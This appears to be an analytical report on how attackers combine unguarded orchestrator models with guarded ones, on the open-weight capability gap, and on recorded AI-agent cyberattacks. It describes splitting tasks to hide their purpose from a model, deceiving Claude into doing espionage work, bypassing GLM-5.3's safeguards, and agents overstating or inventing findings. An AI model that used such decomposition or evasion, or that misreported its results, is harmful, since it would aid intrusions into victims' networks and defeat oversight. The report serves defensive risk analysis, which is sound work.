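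The best direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), whose lead author, Hong, is not the Epoch AI researcher of the same name. The paper reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of the group with models completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

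Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completing the whole set. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may have helped people get further without helping them finish the whole set, which would fit a recomposition bottleneck in lab work, although the trial wasn't designed to measure one.

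The trial's result contrasts sharply with the earlier finding that models made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks at a computer. But the trial doesn't show what would happen today, because its models date from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. It also tested people who asked models for help and then did the work themselves. An agent that planned the whole project, recorded every attempt and decided what to try next might help more, or it might be limited by the same lack of information about what the novice's hands were doing. The trial also doesn't show how much models would help someone who already had laboratory training.

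Automated laboratories could restore some of the retry loop. Robots carry out each step the same way every time, many experiments can run side by side, and instruments return the results as data that a model can read. This reduces the need for manual skill and makes failures easier to diagnose. But these laboratories are expensive, and the people who run them can refuse a customer or ask what an order is for. The laboratories also automate only procedures that someone has already made reliable on their machines.

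OpenAI's protein designs show how fast physical testing can make a model useful even when it is usually wrong. In November 2026 the company reported that proteins based on designs by its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 had attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, gives the count as 35 out of 322, or about 11%. Specialised biology models helped complete the designs and choose which to test. An 11% success rate would be useless to someone who could make only one protein and had no way to test it, but a laboratory that can test hundreds gets 35 successes and knows which ones they are.

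The result weakens the idea that physical work always protects against a model's mistakes. It doesn't remove the need for laboratory skill, because OpenAI had access to a working laboratory and the test measured a single, well-defined property. A protein that attaches to its target is only one part of a useful product. Turning that protein into a product would take more rounds of experiments, many of them slower and harder to interpret.

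## Whether an attacker with a strong orchestrator still needs the guarded model

An attacker with a good test of the finished result can use a weak composer. The attacker could instead find a stronger composer, but a model that can integrate difficult work can often do the separate parts too. If that model doesn't refuse, the attacker may have little reason to use a guarded model.

The guarded model should therefore add most when the orchestrator is neither very weak nor very strong. A very weak orchestrator can't turn good fragments into a working result, and a very strong one could have written the fragments itself. Let *p*_g be the guarded model's accuracy on each of *n* parts, and *p*_o the orchestrator's own accuracy on them. If the orchestrator integrates equally well in both cases, with probability *q*, then

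uplift = *q* × (*p*_gⁿ − *p*_oⁿ)

As the orchestrator improves, *q* rises from near zero while the difference in brackets shrinks towards zero, so uplift is small when the orchestrator is very weak or very strong. The table shows the uplift for a task with ten parts and a guarded model that gets each part right 98% of the time. All the accuracies are invented for illustration.

| Orchestrator | Accuracy per part (*p*_o) | Integration (*q*) | Success alone | Success with guarded model | Uplift |
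|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.40 | 8% | 33% | 25 points |
| Strong | 0.93 | 0.70 | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| Very strong | 0.97 | 0.95 | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Equal to the guarded model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The attacker's success keeps rising down the table, but uplift falls after the second row. As uplift falls, withdrawing the guarded model would reduce the attacker's success by less and less, so in that narrow sense the model becomes safer to offer. A developer who looked only at uplift might miss that attacks were succeeding more often.

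A model's place in the table depends on the task, since the same model may be very strong at writing a short program and weak at running a month-long project. As open-weight models improve, an attacker stops needing the guarded model for some tasks and starts to benefit from it on harder ones, where the orchestrator couldn't make use of its help before.

The table is also based on the assumption that accuracy on the parts and skill at integration improve together. They may not, since training can improve a small model's planning without adding any knowledge of biology. An orchestrator that integrates well but has little knowledge would need the guarded model for longer than the table indicates.

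### Larger orchestrators on the fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with four much larger open-weight models as the attacker. Each model split every question into six sub-questions and combined the replies. The table shows the share of the 50 questions answered correctly. The first row, for the original small attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, is only roughly comparable with the others because its results come from the main test, which allowed up to twelve requests per question.

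| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Kimi K2 | about 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

With GPT-5 answering the sub-questions, uplift was 0.37 for Llama-3.1-405B, 0.10 for Qwen2.5-72B and zero for Qwen3-235B. The models that did best alone gained least, which appears to fit what the argument predicts.

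But the four larger models finished within 0.07 of one another when GPT-5 helped them, so nearly all the variation in uplift comes from their unaided scores. Brown and colleagues say that refusals lowered the unaided scores of Llama and Kimi K2, so Llama's 0.37 partly reflects its own safeguards. Llama may have known many of the answers it declined to give. An attacker could remove most of the refusals with modest further training, and the uplift from GPT-5 would then be smaller.

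That leaves the two larger Qwen models as evidence about skill. Their uplifts were 0.10 and zero, with margins of error of about 0.05 and 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Qwen3-235B gained 0.12 (six questions) from Gemini, so its zero gain from GPT-5 doesn't show that a guarded model was useless to it. GPT-5 probably refused many of its sub-questions, since it had answered only 48% of those that Qwen2.5-7B wrote. GPT-5's safeguards may have blocked help that would have benefited the attacker.

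The choice of questions also favours the argument. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that two weak models usually got wrong, which guaranteed that those models would score low alone and have plenty of room to improve. They did not select questions this way for the larger models. If they had chosen questions that Qwen3-235B got wrong, a guarded model might have helped it as much as Gemini helped Qwen2.5-7B. A Qwen3 model was also one of the three whose agreement determined the correct answers, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's score.

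The results don't show small gains for weak orchestrators. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest attacker, gained about 0.54 from Gemini, more than any of the larger models, probably because multiple-choice questions require so little integration. The evidence that weak orchestrators gain little comes from harmless tasks that require harder integration. In SwarmBench, Qwen3-30B with six workers did worse on most tasks than one of those workers did alone. Neither test compared very weak through very strong orchestrators on the same kind of task, so the full curve remains a plausible prediction.

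### Attacks that need no guarded worker

DecompBench, the set of harmful tasks in a simulated company, gives a more practical comparison. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of the 253 tasks, but it passed only 6% of the individual checks and completed no task, so an attacker with nothing better would need a great deal of help.

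An attacker with GLM-5.3 would have much less need for the guarded model. This open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai completed 53% of the split tasks, and an attacker with enough hardware can run it privately. Some guarded workers did better and others did worse, so switching to one wouldn't always help. However, GPT-4o had planned the splits, so GLM-5.3 didn't achieve the 53% alone.

Splitting a task can also help when the model would not refuse the whole task. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused 24% of the whole tasks and completed 16%. If it had attempted the refused tasks and succeeded as often as on the others, it would have completed about 21%, well below the 32% it completed when the tasks were split. Smaller steps were apparently easier for it. An attacker with a strong unguarded model may therefore keep dividing the work, as honest developers do, and give every part to copies of that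 model.

GLM-5.3 has also completed difficult work without a guarded model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. This was a favourable case for a model working alone, because the fixes pointed to the flaws and such attacks are easy to test.

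### What the guarded model may still add

Brown and colleagues give several reasons, including speed, why a guarded model could remain useful to an attacker even if open-weight models caught up. They imagine an attacker whose computer produces one token (a word or part of a word) per second, while the provider's hardware produces 100. A job that needs 100,000 tokens would take about 28 hours on the attacker's computer and 17 minutes on the provider's hardware. That difference could determine whether an agent that plans, tries things and starts again finishes at all.

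This matters less to attackers who can rent hardware. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared running costs. A long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3. At those prices, an attacker wouldn't choose the guarded model to save money.

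A provider may also connect its model to better tools, private data or a longer memory. An attacker can copy ordinary tools by building a scaffold, but can't easily copy a private database. How much these additions help varies by task.

The best reason to combine models is probably that they have different strengths. Brown and colleagues give the example of an unguarded model that knows more about the world and a guarded one that reasons more consistently over long stretches. Suppose a task has five parts that require knowledge and five that require careful reasoning, and each model gets 99% of its stronger kind right and 80% of the other. Either model alone would get all ten right 31% of the time, but the two would succeed 90% of the time if each did only the parts it was better at. These accuracies are invented, but they show how a guarded model could add a lot to an orchestrator that is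 just as good on average.

Liao and colleagues argue that as models get better at predicting text, their answers to sub-questions become more complete, more precise and easier to combine. If so, a stronger guarded model would raise *q* in the formula as well as the accuracy of each part.

All these advantages grow if closed models keep improving faster than open-weight ones, and shrink if open-weight models catch up.

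### How far open-weight models trail

Most estimates of the gap come from taking a leading open-weight model and finding when a closed model first performed as well. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's other estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

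| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated network attacks | up to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
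| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Public benchmarks may understate the gap because developers can tune their models to them. A single test can also mislead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find such flaws, but the model was more than half a year behind on the broader index that Barry used.

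The longer lag on network attacks is probably more relevant to recomposition. AISI's main example of such an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks, but on the long attack it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

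Unlike these estimates, SwarmBench measures integration directly. It found a gap that varied with the task. The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored 3.5 points below GPT-5.4 on filling tables and 13 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on writing surveys.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI puts the average gap on its own index since January 2026 at 8 points. In November, Mantell and Stewart reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 8 points above the score they had given for Fable 5.1 in October. That one update to a closed model raised the score by as much as the average gap.

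The estimates disagree about whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Open-weight models are probably 4 to 7 months behind in most of the abilities measured, with no clear sign that they are about to catch up.

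Some newer models could change this. None of the estimates gives a lag for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, or Amazon's Ergo. But even last summer's models are useful for long tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

### Where safeguards matter as the gap changes

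If the gap stays at four to seven months, safeguards on closed models protect mainly against their newest abilities, because each ability later becomes available without those safeguards. Much of the benefit therefore depends on what defenders do in the meantime. AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, give an example in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similarly capable models became widely available.

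A few months' lead over open-weight models may help defenders less outside cybersecurity. Software developers can often fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine or a system for screening laboratory orders usually takes much longer. AISI also cautions that its cybersecurity results don't show how far open-weight models trail in other abilities.

If the gap closes, refusals and account monitoring at closed providers will protect against fewer attackers. An attacker with an equally good unguarded model could still gain from a guarded model's speed, tools or different strengths, but wouldn't need them. The decision to publish a model's weights would then matter much more, because it can't be reversed. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and first gave access to selected security partners. Fasano and colleagues still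 bypassed the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had already reported a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models.

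Government oversight hasn't fully adjusted to this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not open-weight ones.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, so organisations should concentrate on protecting their own systems. They should do that anyway, since better defences work whichever model the attacker uses. But it is not too late for abilities that open-weight models still lack, because restricting access to the models that have them gives defenders more time.

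If a developer measures uplift against an attacker who has only the best open-weight model, each new open-weight release tends to lower the measured uplift, even when attacks are succeeding more often. Safety tests should therefore also report the attacker's overall success rate.

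## What recorded attacks and cyber tests show about human involvement

Unlike the researchers in the experiments described so far, real attackers often don't know whether their goal is achievable and have no ready-made way to check each attempt. Since late 2025, AI developers and security firms have published detailed accounts of real attacks in which agents did much of the work. The best-documented cases are break-ins to computer networks. This kind of attack suits agents well because the attacker often learns quickly whether a step has worked.

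These accounts tend to sum up AI's role in one figure, such as a percentage of the work. But agents could do 90% of the work in an attack that would still fail without an expert to do the rest, so it is more useful to ask separately who set the goal, who planned, who carried out the parts, who integrated the results and who made the key decisions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

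People chose the targets and built the scaffold. Claude then divided each operation into technical tasks and handed them to other copies of Claude. The scaffold kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and gathered results from many sessions. Claude also sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence and wrote up its work, so that the operators could resume a campaign or hand it to another team. Most of the integration was therefore automatic, but some of it happened in software that skilled people had designed. Anthropic's description does not make clear how much of the coordination came from Claude's own judgement.

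The campaign doesn't fit the usual threat model because Claude, a guarded model, both coordinated the work and carried it out. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. This deception probably gave them a model that was better at combining the pieces than any unguarded model available at the time.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It says people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. They approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked for two to six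 hours, and the review took five to 20 minutes.

People did only about 3% to 5% of the work in those two examples, measured by time, but time is a poor measure of how much skill an attack needs. Someone who knows what a real finding looks like can review a list of findings in ten minutes, while a novice might not manage it in a week.

The review mattered because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to validate everything it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concludes that this checking slowed the campaign. It adds that the attackers relied on familiar tools and put their effort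 into connecting them to Claude. So human skill went mainly into building the scaffold and checking its output, both of which are part of recomposition.

Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that outside researchers questioned the 80% to 90% figure. The estimate warrants caution because Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity but published no calculation. A count of requests would overstate the AI's share, because an agent sends many requests to do what a person might do with one well-chosen command. Anthropic could also see only activity on Claude, so the total would omit any work the operators did by hand or with other models. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's peak speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

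Even the corrected speed is too fast for people typing commands, so agents almost certainly did most of the hands-on work. Speed is weaker evidence that the agents used judgement, since ordinary scanning software also sends many requests per second. The handful of successes among about 30 targets doesn't show the agents' own success rate, because Anthropic was banning the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation and people chose which attempts went ahead.

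### From a state group to students and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the way of working seen in the 2025 campaign. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

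The most professional attacker was a Russian-speaking espionage operation whose activity matched that of a known state-linked group. Agents did much of the work at every stage, and a person stepped in mainly to refine the agents' standing instructions. But Anthropic says a person made each targeting decision when Claude acted inside victims' networks.

Another group, which targeted roughly 50 organisations, included two undergraduates at a Chinese university. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and saved records let each new session continue where the last one had stopped. Some agents looked for unknown flaws in security products, testing each attempt on the group's own copy of the product and revising it until it worked. Retrying this way makes an unreliable composer useful, and it produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month. People did more of the work once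 the group was inside a network.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, delegated more to agents, giving them a general goal and leaving them to study the victim's systems, write programs and keep trying until the task was done. Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the systems they had entered. In one operation, agents did nearly all the work of stealing access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

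One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist also used Claude to build a searchable database of tens of millions of personal records, which would normally take a team of programmers.

Agents were less helpful when the attacker wanted something specific and well protected. A Russian-speaking criminal group found one approach that worked and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 AI companies in four days. The group's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed.

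Across these cases, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Skill that attackers can download

If a scaffold does much of the integration, the people who build scaffolds may matter more than those who run them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact.

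The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 but used only 30 of the attack methods in a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for how it linked ordinary methods into one operation, and they expect scaffolding to become the distinguishing factor between attackers. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in it.

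The finding about scaffolds follows partly from how the score is defined. It rises with the model's contribution, so attackers who let agents run the operation score higher. The score also measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether the attack succeeded, so the weak correlation doesn't show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones.

Most of the accounts fell far short of the 2025 campaign. About two-thirds used Claude to write malicious software, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Guru and colleagues also saw more attackers of low or moderate skill using models during live operations as well as in preparation.

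Attackers don't always need to build their own scaffold. Anthropic found that several groups had used publicly available ones, which reproduce much of what the 2025 group developed for itself. ITPro describes a case from Google in which a criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. The criminal had prepared the instructions in advance as a kind of playbook.

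Scaffolds and playbooks let people reuse someone else's skill, as the reusable split did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Recomposition still draws on human expertise, but that expertise may come from a programmer who has never met the attacker. This works best for attacks that follow a familiar pattern, such as stealing credentials, and a playbook for those is little use to someone whose goal nobody has achieved before.

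### An attack that ran without a person

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agent activity had crossed a significant threshold. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's analysts believe they found the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, with no human involved at any stage of the break-in. Several agents, using both commercial models and models on the attackers' own hardware, used newly published software fixes to develop attacks and launched them automatically. The victims included French websites in media, entertainment and education.

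People still set up the system, connected it to the models and apparently decided what kind of website to attack. The agents then planned and carried out the work, combined the results and decided when to launch.

Google's evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The server held the system, data stolen from victims and scripts for other parts of a break-in. These files are strong evidence that the attackers had automated the work from studying a fix to launching an attack, but weaker evidence that nobody intervened later, because it's impossible to tell from a script alone whether an agent or a person ran it. A comment in one file also described the system as a pilot, so it may have been an early trial.

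The attackers' choice of targets made automation easier. If an automated attack works against 1% of websites, someone who tries it on 1,000 sites and doesn't care which ones will get into about ten. Someone who needs to get into one particular ministry will almost always fail. The first attacker can ignore failures, but the second has to find out why the attack failed and change the plan.

Speed also made the attackers easier to catch. Markovic quotes Google's judgement that such systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and code that defenders can recognise. Google expects both these traces and human involvement to decrease. For now, an attacker who has to stay hidden for months would take a large risk by letting AI agents make all the decisions.

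Many of the attacks that models write don't work. After the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker who collected them would have needed a test to pick out the few that worked.

### Two weeks of work in ten hours

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransom attack on a business. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42 reports that the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while specialised AI agents carried out the work, shared results and changed their plans as they learned more.

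The attack took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally need about two weeks for work on this scale. If that means ten working days of eight hours, the attacker worked at least eight times as fast. The comparison relies on expert judgement because no human team attacked the same network.

The agents also wrote an 80-page audit of the company's security, detailing dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. To write it, they had to combine findings from different parts of the network into one account, as SwarmBench's orchestrators had to do with surveys. The attacker didn't need the audit to be fully accurate, because the break-in had already worked.

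The attacker said during the ransom negotiations that AI did the work, but may have exaggerated. Investigators also found programs that they were highly confident AI had written, and notes that agents had passed to one another. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 called the attack "one of the first few documented agentic breaches" of an enterprise, according to Forkast. If he is right, such attacks were still rare, or firms rarely recognised them.

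In an earlier Unit 42 case, agents found targets, gathered tools and started attacks while a Chinese-speaking operator supervised. *When the Attacker Runs an Agent* (Drakon Systems, 2026) reports that the observed impact was limited. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes further campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

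The table compares who did each job in five of the attacks.

| Attack | Goal | Planning | Carrying out the parts | Integration | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Claude, in a scaffold people built | Claude | Claude and the scaffold, with people checking | People |
| Group with two students | People | Lead agent | Agents, with people more active inside networks | Agents, using saved records | Mostly people |
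| Lone activist | One person | The person and agents | Agents | Agents, in software built with Claude | The person |
| Ransom attack | The attacker | The attacker and agents | Agents | Agents | The attacker |
| Automated attack found by Google | People | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents, once running |

Agents carried out the parts in every case and did most of the work of combining them. The cases differ most in who made the main decisions (last column). People left those decisions to agents only in the attack where the choice of victim mattered least.

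### Counting the incidents

These are among the most striking cases. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, covers a wider range. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. It classes 25 (9%) as run by AI on its own, 67 (23%) as semi-autonomous and 197 (68%) as AI assisting a person.

The share in which AI did some of the attack work itself, either alone or semi-autonomously, has risen quickly.

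| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The "assisted" group includes many frauds with cloned voices or faked video calls. These frauds may need little or no recomposition, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that people integrated the results of 197 complex attacks.

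The database counts published reports, which its compilers say is not the same as counting attacks. Companies and journalists are more likely to write up an attack that seems new, which would inflate the share that AI ran alone. Noisy attacks are also easier to notice than quiet ones. On the other hand, a developer can study misuse of its own model but has no record of what an attacker does with an open-weight model on private hardware. The database may therefore omit attacks that used unguarded models, or understate AI's role in them.

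The evidence also varies in strength. The compilers grade 146 incidents as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Just 57 have two or more independent publishers, so in most cases one organisation's account is the only evidence of how much a person did. Security firms have also started looking for agents, which could account for some of the increase in 2026, from 13 to 79. That increase is probably too large for reporting alone to explain, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

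### A test in which nobody helped

Researchers can observe human involvement directly in a test because they control the test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

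People set the goal and gave the models their starting access. From then on, the models planned, did the work, interpreted the results and made every decision. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

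GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even if a typical run costs several times that, an attacker could afford many failed attempts for each success, though GPT-6.2 Astra did not fail that often.

Succeeding in all 12 runs is also evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate on this network is probably higher. But all 12 runs used the same network. When METR ran other tasks repeatedly, the runs of each task usually ended the same way, so a model that always succeeds on one network may always fail on another.

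The change from one model to the next was abrupt. In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step can cause such a jump. In a chain of 100 steps, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step would raise the overall success rate from 37% to 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have lacked one necessary ability, such as finding a weakness that nobody had planted. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

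The conditions favoured the models. The researchers had switched off the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. The lack of defenders may matter most, because agents have been noisy in real attacks. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the model in each hour, the model would go unnoticed for five hours only 59% of the time.

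The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously enough to say that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but it was much less consistent in a second set of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a benchmark of complete attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover when an intermediate step fails. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

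These results are the best evidence that a model can do all the recomposition for a network attack without a person. Over several hours, a model had to work out what each discovery meant, fit it together with earlier ones, and change its plan when something failed. Nobody gave it a list of parts or told it which were missing.

### Splitting to hide and splitting to cope

Some attackers split up work to hide the purpose from a model or its provider. Others split it because it is too large for one agent or because many agents can do it faster. People often confuse the two, but only the first is a decomposition attack in the sense used here. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attacker would still split the work if the model never refused anything.

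The 2025 espionage group had both reasons to split up its work. Each task looked innocent on its own, and the group needed many agents to work on about 30 targets. In the Zero Energy test, the tasks did not need to be disguised because the researchers had switched off the cyber safeguards.

The attackers in the 2026 cases seem to have divided the work mainly to make it manageable, rather than to hide its purpose from the agents. The agents in Unit 42's ransom case passed notes to one another, and those in the group with two students shared target lists and standing instructions. An attacker trying to hide the purpose from each agent would avoid such records because they could reveal it. These attackers may still have misled the models in other ways.

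Integration is easier when the agents can share what they know. Workers that don't know what their parts are for are more likely to make incompatible assumptions, which leaves the orchestrator more to repair. The successful attacks of 2026 are therefore good evidence that agents can integrate a large operation whose purpose they can see, but weaker evidence that an orchestrator could do as well with fragments from workers it has to mislead.

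A provider that monitors requests over time may recognise an attack even when it is split into parts that seem harmless. Irregular argues that the sequence of steps was the real signal in the 2025 campaign. An attacker with a capable unguarded model can ignore such monitoring but will still divide a large job among agents. As open-weight models improve, more attacks may involve splitting up the work without hiding anything from the model.

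### Who gained ability and who gained speed

If a novice uses AI to do something they couldn't have done in any amount of time, that is direct evidence that AI has replaced the skill of recomposition. An expert who uses it to finish two weeks' work in ten hours shows only that AI makes the work faster.

The 2025 espionage campaign mainly shows experts gaining speed and scale from AI. Its operators could build a complex scaffold and recognise false findings, and a state-sponsored group could probably have attacked the same targets without AI, given more people and time. The Russian-speaking espionage operation also shows experts gaining speed and scale. Unit 42's ransom case probably does as well, since the firm describes an attacker who understood how to use agents effectively.

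The students fall in between. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they weren't novices. But they ran a programme of research and espionage that would once have required a larger and more experienced team. AI may have supplied some knowledge they lacked as well as extra labour.

The ShinyHunters affiliates' case is better evidence of new ability, at least in one respect. If the operators didn't understand the systems they had entered, the agents supplied the judgement needed to adapt a general goal to an unfamiliar setting, which is part of recomposition. But the operators were practised criminals who knew how to obtain access and sell data.

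The lone activist is the strongest candidate for a novice who gained ability through AI. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats, but it doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude. Someone who could direct a team of agents and build tools around them may already have been a good programmer. The activist's work can't settle whether they were a novice because, as Anthropic observes, a sophisticated attack no longer reveals much about the attacker's skill.

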